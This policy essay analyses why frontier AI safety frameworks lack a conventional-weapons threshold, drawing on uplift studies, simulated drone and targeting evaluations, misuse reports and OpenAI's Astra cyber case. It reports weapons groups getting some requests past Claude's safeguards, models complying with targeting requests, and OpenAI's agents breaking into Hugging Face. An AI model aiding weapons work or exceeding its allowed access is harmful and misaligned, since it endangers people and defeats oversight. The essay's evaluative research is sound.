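Defenders of short frameworks can answer all these objections by pointing to the burden a threshold places on a company that takes it seriously. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one case in detail. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It also moved risky work into more isolated computing environments and began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools. It estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running it.

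Some of this expense came from the break-in rather than the threshold. Even so, a company with 30 thresholds would face decisions like these much more often. It might run out of specialists who can design the tests, or its leaders might learn to explain away every alarm. It is better to have a few thresholds that stop a release than many that the company ignores.

Both companies cite focus as a reason for their choices. Anthropic wants to limit its policy to the central measures for the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, rather than address every obligation it faces. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the five criteria as a way to decide which capabilities deserve advance preparation.

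The need for focus is a good argument for a short list, and it probably justifies putting pandemics ahead of amateur missiles. It doesn't settle whether conventional weapons should rank below chemical ones. It also doesn't apply to less demanding commitments. For the subjects on its research list, OpenAI promises only to develop threat models, work on better tests and share summaries where feasible, none of which would stop a release. Adding conventional weapons to that list would take a few researchers' time.

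The Frontier Model Forum expects the list of domains to change as evidence and expert agreement develop, so a developer could reconsider conventional weapons without abandoning the catastrophe standard. OpenAI said in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security, and it did not mention adding any new kind of weapon.

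## The case that conventional-weapons uplift is too hard to measure

According to the measurement explanation, developers leave out a conventional-weapons threshold because they have no reliable way to tell when a model makes a conventional attack easier, even if they agree that such an attack might be bad enough to belong in their frameworks. A threshold that nobody can test will either hold back harmless models or, more likely, hold back none, and the company that publishes it will look more careful than it is.

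Of the developers discussed so far, only Anthropic has given a reason of this kind for not evaluating weapons work. It said that AI research is "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains". That is plausible, because an AI company can watch whether its models speed up its many AI researchers. It doesn't employ missile designers, and the firms that do mostly keep their work secret.

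Even if an AI company hired a few missile designers, it would still struggle to measure how much its model helps with conventional weapons. The weapons work that is easy to test on a computer, such as writing flight software, is mostly work that civilian engineers do too. The work specific to weapons involves explosives, metalwork and live firing, which an AI company can't easily test. The company therefore risks designing a test so narrow that passing it means little, or so broad that it flags every model that is good at engineering.

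### What a sound test needs

An uplift study needs a comparison group without the model, so it takes a lot of work even for weapons that the frameworks already cover. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon's researchers and outside specialists in weapons and terrorism invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants, most of whom had a little relevant education. One group planned a hypothetical attack with only a search engine, another used a model that Amazon had not yet released, and a third planned without the model on one day and revised the plan with it on another. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

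The researchers defined material uplift in advance as an improvement that was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. For chemical weapons, experts rated the model's teaching as expert-level or better in 69% of cases, yet the study found no material uplift. So a model can give excellent instructions without improving people's plans much more than a search engine would, and a high score on a knowledge test isn't enough to establish material uplift.

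A test also has to cover the whole task. Amazon's participants had to plan everything from acquiring materials to avoiding the police, because someone who gets stuck at one step ends up without a weapon. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* tested models on a less alarming task, making a drone find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, split the task into five parts and compared the work of 15 models from three developers with solutions that its staff had written with the help of coding agents.

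The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat those solutions on four of the five parts in at least one of ten attempts, and on three parts on average. It did poorly at turning video of the office into a map. When Andon Labs tried the full task on a real drone, the mapping errors caused navigation to fail, and the drone flew into a wall that the model had misidentified as a doorway. Testing only the following and detection parts would have made the model seem ready.

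Materials and manufacturing are harder to include. In *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), the reporter Matt Smith describes spending months trying to build an autonomous attack drone with the help of four chatbots, using chalk in place of explosives. With a chatbot's help, he got the onboard computer to recognize and track a moving target in a day, but the aircraft took months, several hired experts and many spare propellers. On its first autonomous flight, it followed its route and then crashed a few feet from where it had taken off.

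One man's project can't establish uplift, since nobody knows how far he would have gotten with a search engine. But it does suggest that the bottleneck for amateurs is physical. If the chatbots had been tested only on software, they would have been rated extremely helpful, even though he ended up with a wreck.

The remaining requirement is a way to tell weapons work from ordinary engineering. Josh Holder, an aerospace engineer, built a separate benchmark called DroneBench, which tests whether models can control an unfamiliar system, estimate a drone's position, fly it between points and train a small model to follow visual directions. He wants developers to test these skills for the same reasons that they test biology. But none of his four tasks involves a weapon, so passing them shows only that a model is good at engineering, although a model that fails them probably can't help a drone builder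 much.

Holder also doubts that uplift is the main danger. He argues that one drone can do only limited damage, and that a motivated attacker could have done all this in 2022 because the knowledge amounts to a few hundred lines of well-documented code. If he is right, a careful study might find that even an excellent model adds little. Small uplift would be a reason to leave the threshold out, but a developer would have to measure the uplift to know that it is small.

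Small controlled trials of physical engineering are possible. Anthropic randomly assigned employees to program a robot dog, with or without Claude's help, to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed more tasks and worked faster on average. Holder puts the speedup at about twofold. A trial with a drone and a harmless target would take more time and money but need the same basic design.

### The nuclear precedent

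Secrecy also makes uplift hard to measure, because a company can't grade its model's answers unless someone who knows the correct answers is allowed to help. Secrecy was one of OpenAI's reasons for moving nuclear weapons to its research list.

Anthropic dealt with the problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The agency began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

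After a year of these tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development. The agency wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff could see, and they used it to build a classifier, which the company announced in August 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it can be hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from somebody who wants to build a bomb.

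The NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic wouldn't share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial conversations, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms in this test. In real use, it raised some when events in the Middle East got people talking about nuclear weapons, but a second system that looked at flagged conversations together identified them as harmless.

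The partnership shows that a company and a government can get around secrecy. It is less useful as a model for measuring uplift, because a classifier detects what a conversation is about, not how much the model's answers would help. It also didn't lead to a lasting threshold. Anthropic has a tested nuclear classifier, but its current framework has no nuclear threshold, so being able to test for something evidently doesn't guarantee its inclusion.

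The Pentagon would be the natural partner for conventional weapons. In November 2024 the US government created the TRAINS Taskforce to coordinate testing of advanced models for national security risks. NIST, the federal standards agency, listed "conventional military capabilities" among the task force's subjects, alongside nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. The members included the Pentagon office that signed the $200 million contracts the following year. Officials therefore thought conventional weapons were worth testing for, but none of the task force's results on them appear to be public.

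How much secrecy matters depends on the weapon. Amateur drone builders rely on published designs and parts that anyone can buy, so a developer could test for that kind of help without a security clearance. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for advanced missiles. Holder suspects that models are relatively weak at drone control because most of the relevant code is in defense contractors' restricted files. A tester without access to those files would have trouble judging whether a model had caught up with the professionals.

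### Anthropic's targeting tests

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, which covers evaluations of intelligence targeting (working out who and where people are) and software for armed drones. Anthropic tested four of its own models and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

One targeting test had 200 tasks based on invented social media posts about protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. The models had to match accounts belonging to the same person and sort people by how relevant they were to an investigation. Claude Mythos Preview did best at both. Kimi K3 kept up with the leaders on the easy and medium matching tasks but fell behind on the hard ones.

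The median task was about 37,000 words long. Anthropic estimates that an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read that much, while Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. However, nobody gave the tasks to real analysts. Anthropic also warns that the invented posts are repetitive and unnatural, so it uses the scores to compare models, not to measure how well they would do in practice.

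Two other tests used real material. In one, the models had to work out without any tools where each of 6,000 photographs was taken. In the other, they had a search tool and had to locate the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of each user's posts, which came from a public 2010 dataset.

| Model | Photos, median error | Photos placed within 1 km | Homes, median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
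| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

For the photographs, Anthropic used players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess where a street scene is, as the human comparison. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km, and good but less exceptional players had a median error of 1,714 km. The comparison is rough because the players could look around each scene, which helped them, but they saw only streets, while the models saw all kinds of places. Still, the Mythos models' lead over the best players is large.

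Locating people from their posts was less precise than the medians might suggest. Always guessing New York would have given a median error of 727 km, so the models clearly extracted some information from the posts. But they reliably placed only 135 users, or 8%, within a kilometer of home, and Anthropic attributes 23 of those to luck. Most of the other 112 had mentioned a street, a campus building or some other named place.

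These tests concern surveillance more than weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that they mostly involve people in large cities and don't reproduce the task of pinpointing someone on a battlefield in near-real time. A threshold for systems that aim weapons would need a test closer to that task.

### The simulated drone tasks

The drone tests come closer to what a conventional-weapons threshold would cover. Each model received written instructions and a simulated small drone, wrote software to fly it, saw how each test flight went, and revised its work. It had 12 flights per trial, or 15 in the payload test, and Anthropic ran five to ten trials at each level of difficulty. Conditions varied slightly between flights so that a model couldn't memorize the answer.

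The drone had to fly into a vehicle in the guidance test and drop weights on a target in the payload test. A payload flight counted as a success if its median miss was at most five meters, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade. The table shows success rates at some of the difficulty levels.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, parked vehicle in bright colors | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
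| Guidance, same vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Guidance, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Payload, stationary target | Nearly all | 92% | Nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| Payload, slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under half |
| Payload, weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

Opus 5's guidance score depends heavily on the easy cases. It hit the vehicle in 20% of 540 launches (five trials of 12 launches in each of nine settings), for 108 hits. Nearly half of those hits, 48, came from the easiest setting, where the vehicle was parked and brightly colored and Opus 5 hit it in 80% of 60 launches. When the vehicle's color blended into the background, Opus 5 hit it 8% of the time and no other model hit it at all. None of the models could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading the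 drone or surrounded by decoys.

In the navigation test, the drone had to reach a destination, sometimes with a missing or false GPS signal. With a good signal, every model except Sonnet 5 succeeded. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 got within five meters on about a third of its flights and typically missed by 15 to 20 meters. The two Mythos models typically missed by just under 30 meters, and Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 by well over 100. All the models did badly when somebody subtly falsified the signal, and none succeeded at the hardest level.

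The Mythos models were far better than Opus 5 at locating photographs in the targeting tests, but Opus 5 was better at guiding a drone. A developer therefore can't assume that its strongest model overall is also its strongest at weapons software. This also weakens Anthropic's case for using AI research ability as a stand-in for the other fields in its policy, although Anthropic did not compare the drone scores with AI research scores.

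Anthropic ran all its tests in simulation, with simplified scenery and a more basic camera than some real drones have, and it acknowledges that nothing replaces hardware tests for equipment that has to work on a battlefield. It did not measure uplift directly, and it expects that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will still hold many groups back. No human engineers attempted the drone tasks, so the scores don't show whether 80% is better or worse than a hobbyist would manage in the same simulator.

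Anthropic nevertheless considers the scores a floor, because the models worked alone, without the internet or a human partner. That is reasonable for what the models can do, but it doesn't make the scores a floor for uplift, because a person without the model would also have the internet and might find software there that already does the job.

### Six weapons cases

Anthropic gives two reasons for taking simulated results seriously. The tests separate strong models from weak ones, so they can at least show a trend. People also already use Anthropic's models for this kind of work. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report the company published at the same time, describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

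In the Yemeni case, a cell in the north of the country worked on three projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The cell used Claude in place of human software engineers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The cell eventually test-fired the guided rocket, apparently without success, since its members asked Claude within hours why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, but it found that the cell had built simulation software it could keep using without Claude.

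The other five cases were:

| Who | What they used Claude for | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in China, probably linked to a defense manufacturer | A system for intercepting torpedoes | A specification, a proposal of more than 200 pages and some of the software |
| A military researcher in China | Planning attacks on an opponent's radar and air defenses | Twelve versions of the software, later set by default to targets in Taiwan |
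| Freelancers in Russia | A swarm of attack drones able to choose targets, including people, without a human | Tests in simulation and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| A procurement manager in Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses, some for defense customers | Price requests, tender documents and supplier searches |
| A defense intelligence writer in China | Researching foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings for senior officials, including a 23-page report |

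These cases show that people working on weapons find Claude useful, but not how much uplift it gives them. In the four cases that involved weapons themselves, the people already had relevant expertise and access to the hardware. The torpedo project probably moved faster with Claude's help, but there is no comparable team working without Claude to measure it against.

The people in these cases are also more capable than the amateurs in the illustrative threshold. The Yemeni cell was working on ballistic missiles, and most of the others had connections to military research or the defense industry. A study of untrained people could find much more uplift because they have more to learn, or much less because they get stuck on the hardware, as Smith did.

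Some of the cases confirm how hard it is to separate weapons work from ordinary work. Each of the Russian procurement manager's requests looked mundane on its own, and eight of the nine accounts linked to the Russian drone group did only ordinary freelance work. An investigator can use context to tell the two apart, such as who is asking and what else they have asked for. A capability test lacks that context but doesn't need it in the same way, because it is meant to show whether the model has the skill. The developer has to make the distinction later, when deciding whom to block.

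Both publications are about adversaries and people who break Anthropic's rules. Anthropic neither reported how lawful military customers use its models nor tested what the models could do for them. The evidence is therefore relevant to a threshold for armed groups and hostile states, but hardly relevant to one that would restrict the company's own government.

### Tests by others

No other developer appears to have published comparable tests, but outsiders have tested several companies' models on related tasks. Andon Labs included models from OpenAI and Google in its drone benchmark. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a November test that asked models to pick out people and targets in drone and satellite images. Most of the drone scenes were artificial. The models usually complied and often marked civilians, and no classifier blocked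 a request.

Vals AI measured what models were willing to do. It did not specifically evaluate their accuracy or establish how effective they would be as part of a real weapon. The results are therefore more relevant to whether existing safeguards work than to whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

Vals AI also points out that researchers have paid much less attention to conventional weapons than to CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. This could make conventional-weapons uplift look harder to measure than it is. Specialists spent years developing the biological tests and haven't put the same work into tests for conventional weapons.

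### From a score to a threshold

Anthropic's tests would need much more work before anyone could base a threshold on them. If a developer used the guidance test as a warning sign for the illustrative threshold, with a hypothetical cutoff of 50% success, three models would pass it on the parked vehicle, but none would pass it on the average of all nine settings. The developer would have to choose between these measures before seeing the scores, and its choice should depend on the harm it is worried about. A militia needs much less capable software to hit parked fuel trucks than to hit moving, camouflaged vehicles.

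The score also has to be compared with a human baseline. Suppose hobbyists with a search engine hit the parked vehicle 75% of the time, and those who also had Opus 5 hit it 80% of the time. Under Amazon's rule, a material gain is at least 10 points on a 100-point scale, so this 5-point gain wouldn't qualify. If the hobbyists without Opus 5 hit it only 20% of the time, the gain would be 60 points. Opus 5's published score of 80% is consistent with either result.

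The developer would then need evidence that success in the simulator carries over to real equipment. This evidence could be easier to get for drones than for biological weapons. Nobody can ethically carry out a biological attack to see whether a plan works, so Amazon's experts had to estimate the chances of success from written plans. A developer can test a drone harmlessly by having it chase a colored marker or drop a bag of sand, and can see the result within minutes. Explosives and rocket motors are more dangerous to test, so a developer would probably have to rely on written questions or a government laboratory.

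Finally, the developer has to decide what happens when a model exceeds the threshold. After Amazon's study found material uplift for radiological weapons, the company changed the model's training, updated its filters and repeated the tests until the model no longer exceeded the limits. Anthropic added classifiers for weapons development after it discovered the misuse. It concedes that they will be imperfect because the underlying engineering has so many civilian uses, but argues that an imperfect filter is better than none. It did not tie the classifiers to any score, so a model that did twice as well on the drone tests would not automatically get stronger classifiers.

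All this looks manageable for a threshold about amateurs. It is much harder for one about hostile states, because the control group would have to be made up of experienced weapons engineers, and the tests would have to involve problems they find difficult. An AI company could hardly arrange that without help from a government or a defense contractor.

Automated weapons development, as Anthropic's policy describes it, would be even harder to test, because writing guidance software for a small drone is a tiny part of what a large research team does. For this kind of test, Anthropic's claim that AI research is easier to assess still holds up well.

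### The uncertainty that developers accept in biology

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has acted on inconclusive biological tests, so inconclusive results alone are a weak reason to leave out a conventional-weapons threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, in part because better models were available by the time such studies ended. It applied the stronger safeguards anyway. In Amazon's study, biology showed the least uplift of the four areas.

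Anthropic's framework doesn't generally require precise tests. The company writes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so it asks developers for a convincing argument instead. It also suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with lighter safeguards, might be sensible. A threshold for help with armed drones could be of the same kind.

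A developer could reasonably act on weaker evidence of uplift with biological weapons than with drones, because the possible harm is so much greater. But in that case the difficulty of measurement matters only because the stakes are lower for drones, so anyone who argues this way is relying mostly on the explanation that the frameworks focus on catastrophes.

The difficulty of measurement explains why nobody has a precise threshold for state weapons programs or for fully automated weapons research. It explains the lack of a threshold for amateurs less well, because a developer could start with a trial like the one with the robot dog. A few dozen hobbyists, half of them using an AI model, would try to make a harmless drone follow a marker. No developer appears to have published such a trial.

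## Whether dates, risk areas and companies fit the commercial explanation

If defense business led developers to leave conventional weapons out of their safety frameworks, they should have had that business, or at least hoped for it, before they wrote the frameworks. Developers should also have avoided thresholds for other abilities that armed forces buy, and companies without military customers should have felt freer to include conventional weapons. The public record allows a rough check of each prediction.

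### First frameworks and first military work

The table compares the date of each company's first framework with the date it opened its AI to military work. Palantir, Anthropic's partner, is a data-analysis company that works for armed forces and intelligence agencies.

| Company | First framework | Opening to military work | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 19, 2023 | Partnership with Palantir and Amazon to supply defense and intelligence agencies, November 2024 | Framework, by almost 14 months |
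| OpenAI | December 18, 2023 | End of its ban on "military and warfare" uses, January 10, 2024 | Framework, by 23 days |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | End of Google's promise not to build AI for weapons, February 4, 2025 | Framework, by almost nine months |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Pentagon contract, July 2025 | Framework, by five months |
| Meta | February 2025 | Permission for American defense agencies and contractors to use its Llama models, November 2024 | Military work, by three months |
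| Microsoft | February 2025 | Large military contracts for many years | Military work |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Cloud contracts with intelligence agencies since 2013 | Military work |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first three frameworks, and each company left out conventional weapons before it opened up to military work. The clearest case is Anthropic, whose policy took effect more than a year before its partnership with Palantir, so that deal can't have caused the original omission.

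Google was already a defense supplier when DeepMind published its first framework, so its date in the table understates its military business. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, the company had promised not to design AI for weapons but said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

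Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had military business before they published their frameworks, which fits a commercial motive. But all three published in February 2025, when they had several earlier frameworks to imitate, so the dates fit imitation equally well.

### Conventional weapons in OpenAI's early documents

OpenAI wrote about conventional weapons before it had a framework. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the model it released in March 2023, lists "proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons" among twelve kinds of risk. For this risk, OpenAI tested only whether GPT-4 could help people develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that such models can also contribute to conventional weapons such as small arms, but it did not explain why it had not tested for them.

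OpenAI took its definition of proliferation from NATO. The definition covers weapons of mass destruction and their "means of delivery", so a missile counts only as a way of delivering a nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

The choice of testers probably shaped the risk areas more than any customer did. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50. Their main fields included chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, but not conventional arms, and experts mostly raise risks from their own fields. OpenAI acknowledged that its recruitment probably favored risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

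The testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes shortened the research by several hours. OpenAI could have used the same method for other weapons, such as drones or rockets.

Guns appear elsewhere in the system card. An early version of GPT-4 gave advice when asked where to buy unlicensed guns, and OpenAI trained the released version to refuse. OpenAI thus treated help with ordinary weapons as something the model should refuse, and help with weapons of mass destruction as a capability to investigate. The same division exists today between its usage policy and its framework.

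All this happened about ten months before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. This timing is the best evidence against a simple commercial account of how the gap began at OpenAI.

By the autumn of 2023, the word "conventional" was no longer on the list. In a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said it intended to track cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomous replication. That December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) kept the first three categories and broadened the fourth to model autonomy. OpenAI described the four as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and said it wanted to keep the list fairly compact.

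This supports the catastrophe-focus explanation, but not perfectly. OpenAI's 2023 definition of severe harm was hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for "many individuals". A wider range of conventional attacks could meet that definition than the later one, which required thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI was also particularly worried about biological and chemical weapons because their materials are easier to get than those for nuclear weapons, but the parts for a small armed drone are even easier to get.

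### Expected business at OpenAI

OpenAI released its first framework 23 days before its new usage policy, but that gap is too short to rule out a commercial influence. Companies rarely plan and rewrite a major policy in three weeks, so some people at OpenAI were probably already preparing to allow military work when the framework came out.

The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reports that OpenAI's old usage policy listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate forbidden uses. The new policy removed the ban on military use but kept the ban on developing or using weapons, as an example of harming others. OpenAI said it wanted to make the policy clearer and more readable, and that it hoped to pursue national security uses that fit its mission.

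As an example, an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Verdict said the company was "already working with DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools to secure open-source software. This was probably the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest DARPA announced in August 2023 with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two companies to publish frameworks, already had a link to a defense agency when they wrote them.

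OpenAI also had an indirect commercial interest through Microsoft. Two critics, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and Sarah Myers West, pointed out to The Intercept that Microsoft was a major defense contractor, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and resold its software. A framework that embarrassed Microsoft's military customers could therefore have hurt OpenAI even while OpenAI's own policy banned military use.

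These connections make it reasonable to suspect that expected business explains the omission, but they don't fit it very well. The military work OpenAI named in January 2024 was cybersecurity, and three weeks earlier it had published a threshold for cyberattack. If expected sales had shaped the list of risks, cyberattack should have been the first risk left out. A threshold for missile design would hardly have interfered with its work securing open-source software, and OpenAI had kept its ban on weapons development.

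Suchman suggested a subtler commercial reading, in which OpenAI's change from "military and warfare" to "weapons" might have left it room to support military operations as long as it didn't directly develop weapons. That would have been a good reason to keep weapons rules narrow. It's less clear why a company with this plan would avoid a test for weapons design, since its policy still forbade designing weapons.

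### Revisions after military work began

The dates fit the commercial explanation better when it is used to explain why the gap persisted. Google DeepMind (2025) issued version 2.0 of its framework on February 4, 2025, the same day that Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. The revision widened DeepMind's weapons coverage from biological weapons to all of CBRN, but no further. Google had relied on the promise, rather than a test, to keep its AI out of weapons for almost seven years, and it did not replace the promise with a threshold for conventional weapons.

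Similarly, OpenAI formed a partnership with the arms maker Anduril in December 2024 to improve defenses against drones, and four months later it published a revised Preparedness Framework that still didn't cover conventional weapons. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It didn't announce the same arrangement for conventional weapons, though it could have, since it already had a usage rule against them.

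The pattern continued in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. Three days later, the usage policy that explicitly forbids work on conventional weapons took effect. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had included a procedure for filling gaps of this kind. In it, OpenAI promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", partly by watching how people misused its models, and to assess continually whether it needed a new category.

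Anthropic is a counterexample. In March 2025, less than five months after announcing its Palantir partnership, it added the CBRN threshold for help to state weapons programs. Selling to defense and intelligence agencies did not stop the company from addressing governments' weapons in its framework, at least unconventional ones.

The record offers little to distinguish a company that left out conventional weapons to protect new contracts from one that never reconsidered its original list of risk areas. Google's and OpenAI's decisions give the commercial explanation some support, because both companies relaxed their rules on military work without adding a safety test to compensate. These decisions show that the companies wanted more freedom to do military work, but not that they considered a conventional-weapons threshold an obstacle to it.

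### The cyberattack threshold and the release of Astra

Most of the companies METR compared have a threshold for cyberattack, and in 2026 OpenAI's threshold delayed a major product. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want tools for breaking into computers as well as for protecting them, so if developers avoided thresholds for abilities that such customers value, cyberattack should be missing from the frameworks too.

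A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest level for cyberattack, if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

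Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Eleven days after the first announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of this came from the break-in at Hugging Face.

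OpenAI kept the threshold when it became expensive. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on September 1, concluded that Astra had reached Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. In case it had seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

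OpenAI put the following limits on the release:

- Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first. OpenAI planned to extend access to more people who defend computer systems.
- OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more. In tests with attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.
- Automatic monitors could pause or stop suspicious activity, and OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

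The last of these is the kind of burden that a filter for weapons engineering would place on civilian customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that even work unrelated to cybersecurity could suffer. OpenAI accepted this drawback, as Anthropic did with its biological filters.

The delay was short, however. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on August 28. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the company had released Astra by September 4, four weeks after its first warning. Later that month, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported another withdrawn release and a likely delay to GPT-6.1. This second case is weaker evidence because security worries can hold back a release without any threshold.

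The Astra case suggests that companies could afford a conventional-weapons threshold. A company can declare that a model has reached its highest danger level, limit the most sensitive uses to people it trusts, and put the model on sale within a month.

A defender of the commercial explanation can reply that cyberattack is a special case, because the victims are often the developer's own customers, such as banks and software companies that want protection from AI-assisted attacks. OpenAI is also a target, and in this case its own agents had caused the trouble. It also sells AI to people who defend computer systems, so warning about dangerous hacking ability helps advertise that product. Developers therefore have commercial reasons both for and against a cyberattack threshold. A conventional-weapons threshold would offer them few comparable benefits, partly because a militia's missiles rarely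 threaten their customers.

This reply is persuasive, but it changes the explanation. Developers would be choosing thresholds that protect paying customers and neglecting those that protect people who don't buy AI, instead of avoiding thresholds because armed forces want the capability. The biological threshold counts against this version too, because it protects everyone and brings in little revenue.

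The commercial costs of the cyber threshold also came late. In March 2023, OpenAI's testers found GPT-4 poor at building attacks on software, so the company could promise restrictions that December without expecting to need them soon. It could have made a promise about missiles at equally little commercial cost, so cost doesn't explain why it included only cyber in 2023. Current models already do well on some simulated drone tasks and might quickly cross a conventional-weapons threshold added now. Developers therefore have a stronger commercial reason to leave out the threshold in 2026 than they had when they first wrote their frameworks.

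The comparison also depends on the company. Anthropic's current framework has no cyber threshold, so its list is not evidence that Anthropic treats cyberattack and conventional weapons differently for commercial reasons.

### Companies with and without military customers

The pattern across companies is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if defense business caused the gap, since the companies that do the most of it should then list the fewest weapons. Only Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, xAI and Nvidia have editions that cover all four CBRN weapons. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have sold to the Pentagon for years, and xAI won its contract a month before the edition compared here. G42, Magic and Naver have shorter lists.

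Nuclear weapons are an especially good test of the commercial explanation because only governments can lawfully buy help designing them. A company that wanted to remain free to do every kind of weapons work for governments would leave nuclear weapons out of its safety framework, but Microsoft and Amazon include them.

These numbers are tiny, and company size could easily explain the pattern, since a large company can hire more specialists. The trend over time also fits the commercial explanation slightly better. In METR's March 2025 comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI still listed all four types of CBRN weapon. Both have since dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, and their government business grew over the same period. However, OpenAI's stated reasons are plausible, and nobody has shown that either company sells help with nuclear warheads, so it isn't obvious what sales the change would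 protect.

Magic, a start-up that makes AI models for programming, is the most useful example at the other extreme because it had no known military customers when it published its policy in 2024. The policy listed cyberattack, AI research, autonomous replication and "potentially" biological weapons, but not conventional weapons. Magic could have added them without losing a defense contract, so the same omission can arise without defense business. This doesn't show why larger companies omitted them, because a start-up has few staff to think about weapons and may hope for military customers later.

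Naver and Cohere are less useful comparisons because METR found no capability thresholds at all in their frameworks or in Nvidia's. Cohere also concentrates on risks to the businesses that use its models, so it had little reason to consider what a militia might do. G42 is also an imperfect comparison because it has close ties to the government of the United Arab Emirates.

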